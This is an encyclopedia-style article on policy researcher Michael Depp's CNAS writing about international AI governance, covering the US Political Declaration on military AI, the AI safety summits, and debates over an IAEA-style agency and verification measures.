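# Michael Depp's work at CNAS on international AI safety diplomacy

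## Depp's publications and the diplomacy they addressed

Michael Depp is a policy researcher who has written since 2023 about how the United States should seek international agreement on artificial intelligence. He did most of this work as a research associate at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank on US defence and foreign policy, where he worked on the AI Safety and Stability project. His CNAS profile lists his subjects as the international governance of AI, its military uses, and its place in nuclear weapon systems. Before joining CNAS, he worked on technology policy as a program coordinator at the EastWest Institute, a conflict-prevention organisation, and was a junior fellow and program coordinator at ORF America, the US affiliate of an Indian think tank. The author note to CNAS's 2023 response to the White House executive order on AI now describes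 him as a former research associate.

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, leaders of AI companies and some heads of government began to call for international rules. Some wanted a new global agency, others a treaty, and others voluntary principles. Depp mostly argued for starting with modest commitments that many states could accept, then pushing governments to make them concrete.

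### Treaties, norms and political declarations

A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it under international law. A government often needs its legislature's approval to join one. A norm is a shared expectation about how states behave. States follow norms out of habit and concern for their reputation, and a state that breaks one risks losing only trust and standing. In a political declaration, governments state how they intend to act without taking on a legal duty. They often use declarations to get norms started.

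The most important example for Depp's work is the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (the Political Declaration). The Lieber Institute, in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explained that the declaration has no legal force and aims to build support for norms. Such a declaration can still blur the line between law and norm, because it may repeat duties that states already have. Charlie Dunlap, a retired US Air Force major general, complained of this in *The law and the U.S.' new declaration on military uses of AI* (2023) and wanted Washington to spell out which guidelines international law requires and which are only policy.

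A declaration with one signatory is a statement of national policy. Depp (2023) writes in *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* that the principles become normative only after other countries make similar declarations and adopt similar practices.

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023) came out of a workshop that OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab hosted, and Depp was one of its 23 authors. Confidence-building measures are steps that make rival states more predictable to each other, such as crisis hotlines or rules for how hostile navies behave when they meet at sea. They are weaker than treaties, but the paper gives several reasons a government might choose them. Fewer parties have to bargain over them, so they take less time and money. Governments that would not stake their credibility on a treaty may still take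 part, and a small measure can later grow into a formal rule.

Shoker and colleagues also pointed out that the UN talks on conventional weapons cover only what the forum identifies as a weapon, which leaves out most generative AI. They counted it as an advantage that states can easily modify or discard voluntary measures, but it is also a weakness, since a government can abandon a measure in the crisis that called for it.

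Depp's emphasis shifted between April and July 2023. In April he defended the Political Declaration, arguing that a framework of norms could keep up with the technology better than a treaty and might later serve as the blueprint for one. In July the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies, and CNAS staff annotated the announcement line by line in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023). Depp commented there that the administration had been busy on AI risk but, unfortunately, mostly with non-binding statements and voluntary frameworks. He added that going further would take Congress and "international agreement beyond just principles". He seems to have regarded the declaration as a first step, which would make the two positions compatible.

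### The diplomacy from 2023 to 2025

The United States launched the first version of the Political Declaration in The Hague on 16 February 2023. Mike Corder of the Associated Press reported that it consisted of best-practice guidelines that were not legally binding. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, invited all states to join, but no other state publicly signed that first version.

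On 1 and 2 November 2023, the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit, which produced the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risk. According to *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025), the signatories acknowledged that advanced AI systems could do serious harm and that reducing the danger required cooperation. The list of signatories was at least as important as the wording, because it included both the United States and China. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), another Washington think tank, called the summit a major diplomatic achievement and noted that Brazil, India and Indonesia had also joined. The British and American governments each announced an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. These were to be the first two in an international network.

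Depp later treated the Bletchley Declaration as a foundation for talks between Washington and Beijing. In The Diplomat's *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* (2024), he proposed that the two governments share standards for testing AI. He also wrote that the declaration contained military recommendations, such as codes of conduct, which they could apply to drones at sea. His reading of the declaration as covering military uses looks doubtful, because the statement from the later Paris summit, which Digital Watch published as *AI Action Summit* (2025), opens with a note that it covers only civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". A code of conduct for naval drones would therefore have extended the declaration beyond the scope of the summits.

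In the same month, the United States also released a revised Political Declaration, this time with the support of other governments. It had more than 50 signatories by March 2024, according to *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), Depp's second article on the subject. President Biden and China's leader Xi Jinping also met in San Francisco that month. Rumours had suggested they would reach an agreement on AI, but the two sides promised only to set up a working group.

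The follow-up was uneven. American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in 2024, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) judged that it "failed to deliver meaningful progress". South Korea hosted the second AI summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. That November the safety institutes met as a network for the first time. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) lists delegates from eight countries and the European Union, but none from China. They pledged $11 million for research on safeguards against deepfakes and fraud, and jointly tested a model in several languages. In the same month China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp's *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) called this step valuable but only a beginning.

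France hosted the third summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 and renamed it the AI Action Summit. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* explained that the new name reflected a turn from safety towards the adoption of AI. The United States and the United Kingdom had both signed at Bletchley fifteen months earlier, but The Cipher Brief's *Expert Q&A* reported that they refused to sign Paris's final statement, which endorsed international governance of AI.

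None of these meetings produced a treaty. By the standard Depp set in July 2023, the safety institutes were the clearest advance beyond principles because they did joint technical work. The nuclear statement was narrower and still non-binding, but it came from the two governments whose agreement was hardest to get.

### What Depp published

Depp wrote short commentaries on these events, some alone and some with colleagues. Besides the works already named, they include *Every Country Is on Its Own on AI* (2023), written with Bill Drexel, a fellow researcher at CNAS, and *Weighing the Risks*, a general article on AI risk for Just Security. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), Depp and Paul Scharre, CNAS's executive vice president, examined what human control over nuclear weapons should mean in practice. Depp also contributed to two CNAS submissions to governments. *Guidance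 for the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris* (Depp, Egan and colleagues, 2024) advised the French hosts, and *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (Chilukuri, Depp and colleagues, 2025) advised the Trump administration.

| Date | Outlet | Co-authors | Thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April 2023 | Lawfare | None | The United States should turn its one-country declaration on military AI into a shared norm, beginning with close allies. |
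| 13 June 2023 | Foreign Policy | Bill Drexel | A global AI agency modelled on nuclear arms control is unlikely to arrive in time. |
| 30 June 2023 | Just Security | None | Different AI risks fall to different actors, who can work on them at the same time. |
| August 2023 | Workshop proceedings | 22 others, including Drexel | Voluntary measures such as hotlines and incident sharing can reduce the danger AI models pose to international security. |
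| 16 January 2024 | War on the Rocks | Paul Scharre | Washington should define human control of nuclear weapons more exactly and seek agreement on it with other nuclear powers. |
| March 2024 | Lawfare | None | The Political Declaration needs more signatories and a new consensus on nuclear weapons. |
| April 2024 | The Diplomat | None | A US–China working group on AI can succeed if it keeps to practical matters. |
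| 26 November 2024 | CNAS comments for the Paris summit | Janet Egan, Noah Greene, Caleb Withers | Summits should produce steps that others can verify, not one more joint statement. |
| 17 March 2025 | CNAS response on the US AI Action Plan | Vivek Chilukuri, Drexel, Egan, Scharre, Josh Wallin, Becca Wasser, Withers | The United States should extend and protect its lead in AI while talking regularly with China about AI security. |
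| 24 June 2026 | War on the Rocks | Scharre | Nuclear-armed states have made modest progress towards agreeing on human control. |

Depp has no known long CNAS report and no known article devoted to the Bletchley summit or the network of AI safety institutes. His views on those subjects come from passages in the works above and from brief comments CNAS collected when the White House made announcements. One set appeared in CNAS's *NOTEWORTHY* on the executive order (2023), published on the day the Bletchley summit closed. The order committed the United States to lead the search for an international framework on AI. Depp approved, and asked what the framework would cover, who would take part and where it would be housed. He expected the effort to take years and to change along the way.

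The four articles Depp wrote alone are the best evidence of his own opinions, which are harder to identify in the joint works. The Action Plan response lists its eight authors alphabetically, so readers can't tell which of them pressed for talks with China. The workshop proceedings count anyone who shared ideas, wrote or edited as a contributor, so Depp's inclusion does not mean he supports every proposal in the paper.

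### How Depp sorted the risks

The Just Security article, *Weighing the Risks: Why a New Conversation is Needed on AI Safety*, is the most general of the pieces he wrote alone. It came out of a dispute over an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. The letter called for a pause in work on the most advanced AI systems. The Distributed AI Research (DAIR) Institute, a group that studies AI's social harms, replied that the real problems were exploitative practices and the concentration of power in AI companies, and that these were already hurting people. Depp took both complaints seriously and worried that a fight over which to put first could delay regulation of either.

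Depp's solution was to ask who could best deal with each risk. Bias, loss of privacy, exploitation of workers and unchecked corporate power existed before AI, and AI makes them worse. Depp regarded these more as policy problems than engineering ones, so he thought governments should take the lead with tools they already have: regulations, standards and benchmarks.

Other familiar problems could grow so large that they become new kinds of problems. Fake video and audio might become so good and so common that people can no longer tell what is real, and automation might replace so many workers that whole economies need rethinking. Depp thought it hard to plan for these problems. He observed that people had once expected truck drivers to lose their jobs first, but artists turned out to have more to fear. A retraining scheme for drivers would have prepared for the wrong event. He wanted governments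 to stay ready and to work with civil society as each problem became clear.

The last danger was loss of control over a powerful system. Depp included malfunctioning autonomous weapons, a badly designed financial model that ruins an economy, and the possibility that a superintelligent system kills everyone. He thought companies would do the most to reduce the risk by researching safety and alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend) and by building new models carefully. He also said governments should fund research and regulate the models, and AI researchers should hold themselves to higher standards than regulators demand.

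The argument assumes that work on one problem takes little away from work on another. That is plausible for an engineer at an AI company and an official who enforces privacy law, but less so for a legislature, which has limited time, and Depp gave governments a part in dealing with every risk he listed. DAIR objected that concrete harms should take priority over future threats that might be overhyped. Depp's reply that the challenges are not mutually exclusive is true, but it does not settle which a legislature should take up first.

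Deliberate misuse also fits awkwardly into his scheme. The article mentions the creation of unknown toxins once, in passing, among the problems for governments. Depp said more in his July 2023 comments on the company commitments, describing biosecurity and cybersecurity risks as existing issues with AI added, so that existing expertise would help. That was a fair description of the models of 2023. By May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment had reported that frontier models had found security flaws experts had missed for decades, and that a model built in either San Francisco or Shenzhen could cause catastrophic harm anywhere. Cybersecurity expertise still helps with such dangers, but no single government can contain them. *Weighing the Risks* assigns work to governments, companies and civil society, but not to any international body.

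## A global AI agency or practical steps at summits

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that AI systems might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. They thought the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to oversee such systems. This agency would oversee only projects above a set level of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. They hoped that tracking computing power and energy use would make the scheme workable. They suggested that companies, and then individual countries, start applying parts of it before any agency existed.

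UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon backed the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In June 2023, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pitched the idea to President Biden and hoped Britain would host the new institution.

The IAEA dates from 1957 and grew out of President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. It promotes civilian uses of nuclear technology and tries to prevent their diversion to military use. States without nuclear weapons let its inspectors visit their power plants and research reactors in return for access to civilian technology. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, judged its inspections extraordinarily successful apart from Iraq in the late 1980s. They also credited the agency with helping to reverse most of the violations it discovered,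 though not North Korea's.

### The dispute over the nuclear model

Drexel and Depp replied to the OpenAI proposal three weeks later in *Every Country Is on Its Own on AI*. They granted that a global body could be very welcome in concept, but given the history and current state of nuclear arms controls, they thought that setting one up fast enough to match AI's progress was "likely a pipe dream".

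The timeline of nuclear regulation supports their argument. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put an international organisation in control of all dangerous nuclear activity, but the Soviet Union vetoed it. The IAEA opened twelve years after Hiroshima. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave its inspectors much more to enforce, took effect in 1970, 25 years after Hiroshima. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the same timetable would produce an AI agency in 2034 and a treaty for it to enforce in 2047, both after OpenAI's ten-year timeframe ends in 2033.

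*Going Nuclear?*, by David Backovsky and Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School in Berlin, answered the sceptics that summer. It named Drexel and Depp among the experts who had warned against copying nuclear governance, but summarised the critics' arguments together, so the points it rebutted are not necessarily Depp's. According to the summary, critics held that nuclear control began with failures and advanced only after crises, and that American efforts to contain the technology did more than international cooperation. Other critics stressed that AI is digital and spreads more easily. Backovsky and Bryson accepted most of the history and agreed that the world could not wait twelve years for an AI agency.

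They based their case for the model on how the IAEA works. It has its own laboratories, can audit both public and private installations, and combines this technical skill with political authority. It is also independent enough to contradict its most powerful member, as it did in 2003, when its director general told the Security Council, against the American position, that inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. They answered the objection that AI is only software by arguing that all computing takes up physical space, uses energy and runs on advanced chips, and that US export controls on those chips already resemble the controls on nuclear equipment.

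Backovsky and Bryson also drew the opposite lesson from the slow timetable. The IAEA had thirteen years to build expertise before the treaty came into force, so they wanted governments to found an AI agency at once and let it mature. That is a good reason to start early, but it doesn't answer Drexel and Depp, because the agency would still be weak during the years that worried OpenAI. Backovsky and Bryson had a more hopeful precedent in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which governments founded in 1988 even though the Reagan administration had rejected the idea of such a body in 1985. But that panel assesses research and can't inspect anyone, which makes it much easier for a reluctant government to accept.

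Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also listed Drexel and Depp's article among the criticisms, and described in more detail what an agency would do. It would write safety standards, monitor whether developers followed them, and share the benefits of AI with member states. Belfield thought the biggest training runs were easier to watch than nuclear material in one respect, because many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. He expected the agency to grow in stages out of cooperation between national safety institutes, much as the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. But he also wrote that building such institutions might take years or decades, which is close to Drexel and Depp's view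 on speed.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn made a more recent case against the analogy in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They pointed out that AI has uses across the whole economy, whereas the most important use of nuclear technology is in weapons. Even one crude nuclear weapon changes a state's position in the world, but the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. Most importantly for an inspectorate, AI has no ingredient like enriched uranium that a few states can withhold from the rest. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of them into China, and better algorithms can partly make up for weaker hardware.

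Much of this disagreement comes from looking at different stages of a model's life. Training the largest models takes enormous data centres, which inspectors could plausibly find and monitor. A finished model is a file, and once its developer has published it, anyone can copy it. OpenAI's leaders were mainly concerned with training, where the nuclear comparison is fairly good. Horowitz and Kahn seem right that the comparison fails for finished models.

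Even in a data centre, inspectors would have to know what to measure. Afina and Lewis noted that nuclear materials leave tiny traces which routine inspections can detect. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that AI capabilities have no equivalent, so an "IAEA for AI" might copy the agency's structure without the knowledge its inspectors rely on. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) is more favourable to the IAEA model, but notes that states apply nuclear export controls themselves, outside the agency. An AI agency would depend on governments in the same way.

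Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and found that its failures can be as instructive as its successes. In one of those works, Boudreaux and colleagues argued that Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like a way to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other states from getting the bomb. If that is right, it could be a long time before Washington and Beijing want a global AI agency, even a well-designed one.

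Drexel and Depp's article has held up as a forecast. Three and a half years after OpenAI's proposal, no such agency exists, and Chatham House, a London think tank, found that no international institution had made substantial progress on governing AI globally. The proposals have still become more ambitious. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that states halt dangerous advances in AI until development can proceed safely.

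### Measures that need no agency

The August 2023 workshop proceedings, to which Drexel and Depp both contributed, dealt with smaller steps. Two of the workshop's groups brought up an "IAEA for AI" when they discussed who might run these measures, though Shoker and colleagues called the analogy potentially problematic. Participants outlined a bargain like the IAEA's, in which states that accepted monitoring would gain access to testing facilities and later to data and subsidies. They doubted that data would attract the United States or China, which already have plenty.

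Several of the measures would help rivals interpret each other in a crisis. One military could use a hotline to ask another whether a person or an AI system was responsible for a threatening act. Hotlines fail if nobody answers, as in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States and the Chinese military refused a call from the US defence secretary. In table-top exercises, officials talk through an imagined emergency and learn how the other side would respond. Under an incident-sharing scheme, developers and governments would report failures and near misses, as airlines do. The participants couldn't settle what should count as an incident, or why a company would report one.

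Other measures would improve understanding of the models themselves. A system card describes a model's intended uses, limits and safety test results. Outsiders often can't check the developer's claims, and a hostile state may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what its models can do. Shoker and colleagues therefore wanted to combine the cards with joint red teaming, in which testers from several organisations try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. They took encouragement from a 2022 NATO cyber-defence exercise with more than 2,000 experts from 32 countries.

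Developers could also share data on requests that models should refuse, such as those about chemical or biological weapons, and common tests of whether models refuse them. This would help small companies that can't afford many outside experts. However, US arms-export rules restrict some of the relevant information, and refusals only cover known dangers.

The proceedings also covered ways to identify AI-generated content. A signed provenance record attached to an image can show which system made it and how people edited it later. A watermark, which is a hidden pattern in the output itself, is easier to defeat because rewording a text or compressing an image can remove it. Some governments may also not want their fakes to be traceable. Shoker and colleagues suggested that states could at least commit to using such tools in their own diplomacy, even if no one else did.

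Companies and governments could start on most of these measures without a treaty, which avoids the problem of speed that Drexel and Depp had raised. But the measures would do much less than an inspectorate, and none would stop a developer from training a dangerous model.

### The advice for Paris

In their comments of November 2024, Depp and three CNAS colleagues advised the French hosts to put the promises of earlier summits into practice. The first of their five recommendations was joint work on model evaluations, the tests that show whether a model can do something dangerous. They warned that small changes in method can alter the results, and that researchers keep finding better ways to bring out what a model can do. Two governments could therefore test the same model and reach different conclusions. Depp and his colleagues wanted states to invest in better methods together and to agree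 on when a model needs testing before release. Belfield described how this could lead to an international standard if the safety institutes agreed on the steps for testing a particular danger and each country wrote those steps into its own regulations.

Depp and colleagues recommended using compute thresholds to decide which models to test. A model trained with more than a set amount of computation would face extra scrutiny. Belfield put the emerging standard at about 10²⁶ operations, five times his figure of 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Developers can estimate the amount before training begins, whereas they often learn what a model can do only afterwards. A threshold also spares most companies any burden, and governments can adopt one without first agreeing on which capabilities are coming.

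The weakness of a fixed computation threshold is that computation is only a proxy for danger. As algorithms improved, the threshold would miss increasingly capable models. The 2023 workshop had already warned that better algorithms, further training of existing models and open-source alternatives would limit the effect of hardware controls.

The next recommendation was research on privacy-preserving verification, which would let a government or company prove a claim about its AI work without exposing the model. Belfield described a scheme in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers too late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) outlined a larger system, with special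 hardware in data centres and a separate facility that both sides trust to run sensitive checks. It estimated that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort.

This is probably the most important of the five recommendations. An AI version of the IAEA would need this technology, and so would any treaty that rivals expected each other to obey. Governments can also start work on the technology before they agree to create an agency.

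Depp and colleagues also wanted existing specialist bodies to handle AI in their own fields. The International Civil Aviation Organization would deal with AI in aviation and the World Health Organization with AI in medicine, leaving the United Nations to concentrate on problems that cut across fields. Each body would need scientists to keep it from adopting technically impossible rules and policymakers to keep it from ignoring politics. Horowitz and Kahn reached a similar conclusion. So did Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), who argued in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that only a network of institutions could respond to the pace of AI. The arrangement suits an AI system that helps to fly an aircraft, but it is less clear who would be responsible for a general-purpose model that can write software, advise patients and assist with a cyberattack.

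Finally, the four told the hosts that governments should agree on specific actions that others could verify, rather than spend the summit negotiating a single statement. Their suggestions included an online platform for experts, arrangements for sharing data and computing power, and a public list of undesired uses of AI. The public list fits poorly with the rest of the advice, because diplomats would have to negotiate it line by line, and it could easily become the kind of statement the four wanted to avoid.

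### Paris and after

The Paris summit in February 2025 went largely the other way. Delegates negotiated a joint statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign it. China did sign, as DGA Group's *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) noted. The US vice president, JD Vance, told the summit, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," according to The Cipher Brief. An opinion column in the Deccan Herald complained that earlier summits had won specific commitments from large companies to let the new institutes test their systems, while the Paris text offered vague goals such as making AI "trustworthy".

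The Paris summit's concrete results were mostly about money. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, recorded that President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in France and that the European Commission's president followed with a €200 billion fund. In hotels around the city, researchers and companies presented their work on security threats and safety frameworks. At Seoul, companies had promised to publish such frameworks in time for Paris, but according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, the French programme included no follow-up.

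Depp and colleagues were right about the risk of negotiating a single statement, since the one in Paris divided governments that had agreed at Bletchley. Their alternative also needed a host that wanted to discuss safety, and France was more interested in investment. The US refusal to sign is further evidence for the 2023 forecast, because an administration that would not endorse general language about international governance was very unlikely to accept foreign inspectors in American data centres.

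Other meetings followed the same course. Lawfare reported that the leaders of the G7, a group of large democracies, had dropped AI-enabled biological threats and deepfake fraud from their statement after Paris and concentrated on adoption and energy. India took over the summit series for February 2026 and called its meeting the AI Impact Summit. Before it opened, the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, was still asking whether governments were interested in testing and evaluation. The Council on Foreign Relations expected people to remember 2025 as the year separate national rules replaced the ideal of a common global approach.

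The AI safety institutes were better placed to continue, because their work is technical and doesn't depend on a summit communiqué. At Seoul, ten countries and the EU had pledged to create institutes and connect them in a network. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* reported that Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France and Canada had since launched theirs, and that China had not joined the pledge. The American institute survived the change of administration, but it dropped "safety" from its name and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Institute for Law & AI described its main task in the Trump administration's AI plan as setting standards with industry and universities. That leaves room for the joint evaluations that Depp and colleagues wanted.

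CNAS's published summary of the Paris comments begins with evaluations but doesn't mention the institutes or their network. The summary of its March 2025 advice on the AI Action Plan doesn't mention them either. Chilukuri and colleagues asked Washington to strengthen its own ability to understand advanced AI, tighten export controls on chips and promote American AI abroad. They described European regulation as well-intentioned but overly burdensome.

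Their most international new proposal was a political declaration on the responsible use of AI in biotechnology. Four months earlier, three of the eight authors, including Depp, had told the French hosts that the world already had plenty of declarations. The two pieces of advice are compatible because one government can issue a declaration without negotiating it first. It would still have to persuade others to join, as the United States had been trying to do since February 2023 with its declaration on military AI.

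## The US declaration on military AI

The Political Declaration covers software for intelligence, payroll and promotions as well as weapons, according to a Lieber Institute commentary by Shawn Steene, a Pentagon official who helped develop the declaration, and Chris Jenks, a legal adviser to the US Army. The November 2023 version lists ten measures. States should take steps such as legal reviews to make sure they use military AI lawfully, and senior officials should oversee the development of systems whose use could have serious consequences. Each system should have a well-defined purpose and undergo rigorous testing for as long as it is in service. It should also have safeguards against failure, such as a way for operators to switch it off.

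States should also reduce unintended bias. Some bias may be intended, as when an army short of air-defence officers wants its promotion software to favour them. Anyone who uses a system or approves its use should be trained well enough to understand its limits and avoid automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output over one's own judgment.

Finally, defence personnel should be able to audit the data and methods behind each system. Steene and Jenks specified that the measure gives this right only to a state's own personnel. One signatory therefore can't check whether another is complying, and has to rely on whatever information the other government chooses to release.

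### Depp's case and the two critics

In April 2023, Depp thought the declaration's broad wording was a strength because many countries could easily agree to it, but he was troubled that none had. At the same conference in The Hague, 57 governments, including China's, endorsed a separate "call to action" on military AI, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law. Depp observed that the call covered much less than the American text.

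He advised Washington to begin with NATO, Australia and Japan, which have similar politics and whose forces already work closely with its own. Agreement with them might also calm European fears that the United States was too permissive about AI. This part of his advice worked out well. The list in the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), released that November, includes Australia, Japan and every NATO member of the time except Norway and Poland.

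Depp also answered two criticisms. One came from campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Stop Killer Robots' *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023) ranked the declaration's commitments among the weakest that any state had proposed in UN discussions. The commitments didn't ban weapons that people can't meaningfully control or systems that target people, and they didn't limit where or for how long a weapon may operate. The campaigners added that the United States had retreated from its own position. It had accepted that some autonomous weapons must be prohibited in a joint UN proposal with Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and South Korea.

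Depp replied that the United States, Russia and China were blocking treaty talks, while norms could adapt sooner and would not rule out a treaty later. He was right about the stalemate, but citing it is an odd way to defend an American document, since the United States helped cause it. He also hoped that such norms might become the blueprint for a treaty. But the main dispute in the treaty talks is over which weapons to prohibit, and the declaration prohibits none, so it could at most guide the parts of a treaty that cover matters such as testing and training. Depp did not respond to the complaint about the joint proposal.

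Dunlap objected for the opposite reason, fearing that the United States would accept limits that international law does not require and then have to fight a large war against an enemy that had accepted none. He cited two army officers who argued that twenty years of counter-terrorism had accustomed commanders and the public to much tighter rules than the law of war requires.

Depp thought this worry strengthened the case for the declaration, because a government that commits itself publicly before it develops a weapon is less likely to treat safety as an afterthought, and a weapon that behaves in unintended ways is no use to an army. That is a good answer on testing and bias. But Depp quoted only the first part of Dunlap's sentence, which went on to describe "an AI-equipped adversary not burdened by self-imposed limits". Careful testing takes time, and Depp's reply doesn't address the risk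 that an enemy who skips some of it will field an adequate weapon first.

Dunlap also viewed the declaration more favourably than Depp's summary suggests. He called it "a useful starting point" and welcomed it as a way to pre-empt regulation that would not serve American interests. A Stop Killer Robots official had similarly accused Washington of trying to undermine efforts towards a treaty.

### The revised declaration

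Counts of the endorsing states differ mostly because they were made on different dates. Vice President Harris announced the first group on 1 November 2023. The Lieber Institute counted 32 states and Depp counted 31, probably because he left out the United States. By mid-November the State Department named 45 states besides the United States, consistent with Depp and Scharre's "over 40" in War on the Rocks. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) gave 47 on 22 November. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) gave 54 for the endorsers' first meeting in March 2024. China was not among the November endorsers, as Amber Wang reported in the South China Morning Post.

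In his March 2024 article, Depp wrote that the new version had solved the most glaring problem of the first. Apart from the removal of a clause on nuclear weapons, he judged every change to the wording an improvement or very minor. The two versions, which Dunlap and the Lieber Institute reproduced, do not entirely support that judgment.

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful use | States take "effective steps" so that they use AI only in line with their legal obligations. | States take "appropriate steps", and also consider using AI to protect civilians. |
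| Bias | "Deliberate" steps to minimise it | "Proactive" steps to minimise it |
| Auditing | Methods and data are auditable. | They are also transparent to the state's defence personnel. |
| Human judgment | Appropriate care includes "appropriate levels of human judgment". | The phrase is gone, but training now has to address automation bias. |
| Switching systems off | Systems should have this ability. | This ability is one example of a suitable safeguard. |
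| Exports | States discuss how to apply the practices to exports of military AI. | No mention |
| Nuclear weapons | Humans keep control of all actions critical to decisions on their use. | No mention |

The changes on bias, auditing and automation bias tightened the text, as Depp said, but others loosened it. The removal of the phrase about human judgment, which Depp didn't mention, was probably the most important of these, because the phrase was the closest the first version came to a general rule on how far people must be involved in using AI weapons. Depp also wrote that the new version had dropped the promise to keep discussing how to carry out the measures, but AGORA's copy of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) still includes it among the closing commitments.

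The loss of the nuclear clause concerned Depp. In 2023 he had called it a particularly powerful norm that should be relatively easy to agree on, since no country had said it wanted AI to control nuclear launches. He was right that governments didn't want this, but many of the new signatories objected to the clause because they believed that agreeing to constrain nuclear weapons would help to legitimise the weapons.

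In February 2023, Dunlap had also argued that a clause requiring human control only for nuclear weapons could imply that other weapons don't need it, because under a common rule of legal interpretation, a text that mentions one thing excludes the others.

Nuclear-armed states later resisted the idea too. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* reported that China rejected the outcome document of the 2024 military AI summit in Seoul mainly because of its language on human involvement in nuclear decisions. In October 2025, Mexico introduced a UN resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, and no nuclear-armed state supported it. By then, Depp had suggested taking the clause to other forums, especially the five permanent members of the Security Council.

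Depp wanted more states to sign the declaration, especially undecided ones in Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia. He argued that a government which talks only to those who already agree is "simply writing down an existing norm". Yet his top priorities were Norway and the Philippines, mainly for military reasons. Norway is an important NATO ally. The United States hoped to base autonomous systems in the Philippines, and a host country that considers such systems unsafe may refuse to work with them. These aims make sense for an alliance, but persuading Norway to sign would do little to change how states behave, which was Depp's own test of a norm. Neither country is on the State Department's November 2023 list, and it is unclear whether either has joined since.

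### The American withdrawal from the process

At the March 2024 meeting, 161 participants from 60 countries planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. According to one Just Security article, this process stopped when the US administration changed in 2025. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, written in July 2026, described the American efforts as suspended. There is no mention of a formal withdrawal in either article, so the declaration seems to remain in place without US leadership. Depp had warned in 2023 that it could "easily die on the vine" without significant American effort.

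Under the new administration, the United States also voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on military AI in October 2025 that it had previously supported. It argued that the resolution might lead to "centralized control over a critical technology".

*Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (Ariga, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 directs the military to deploy the most advanced models within 30 days of their public release. The strategy also puts speed ahead of the usual oversight and certification, on the grounds that moving too slowly is more dangerous than using imperfectly aligned AI. In his reply to Dunlap, Depp had expected a public commitment to keep safe design from becoming an afterthought, but the commitment did not bind the next administration, which accepted only the limit of "any lawful use". That limit is close to Dunlap's principle that existing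 law is enough, though Dunlap also wanted strict adherence to that law and a careful study of how it applies to AI.

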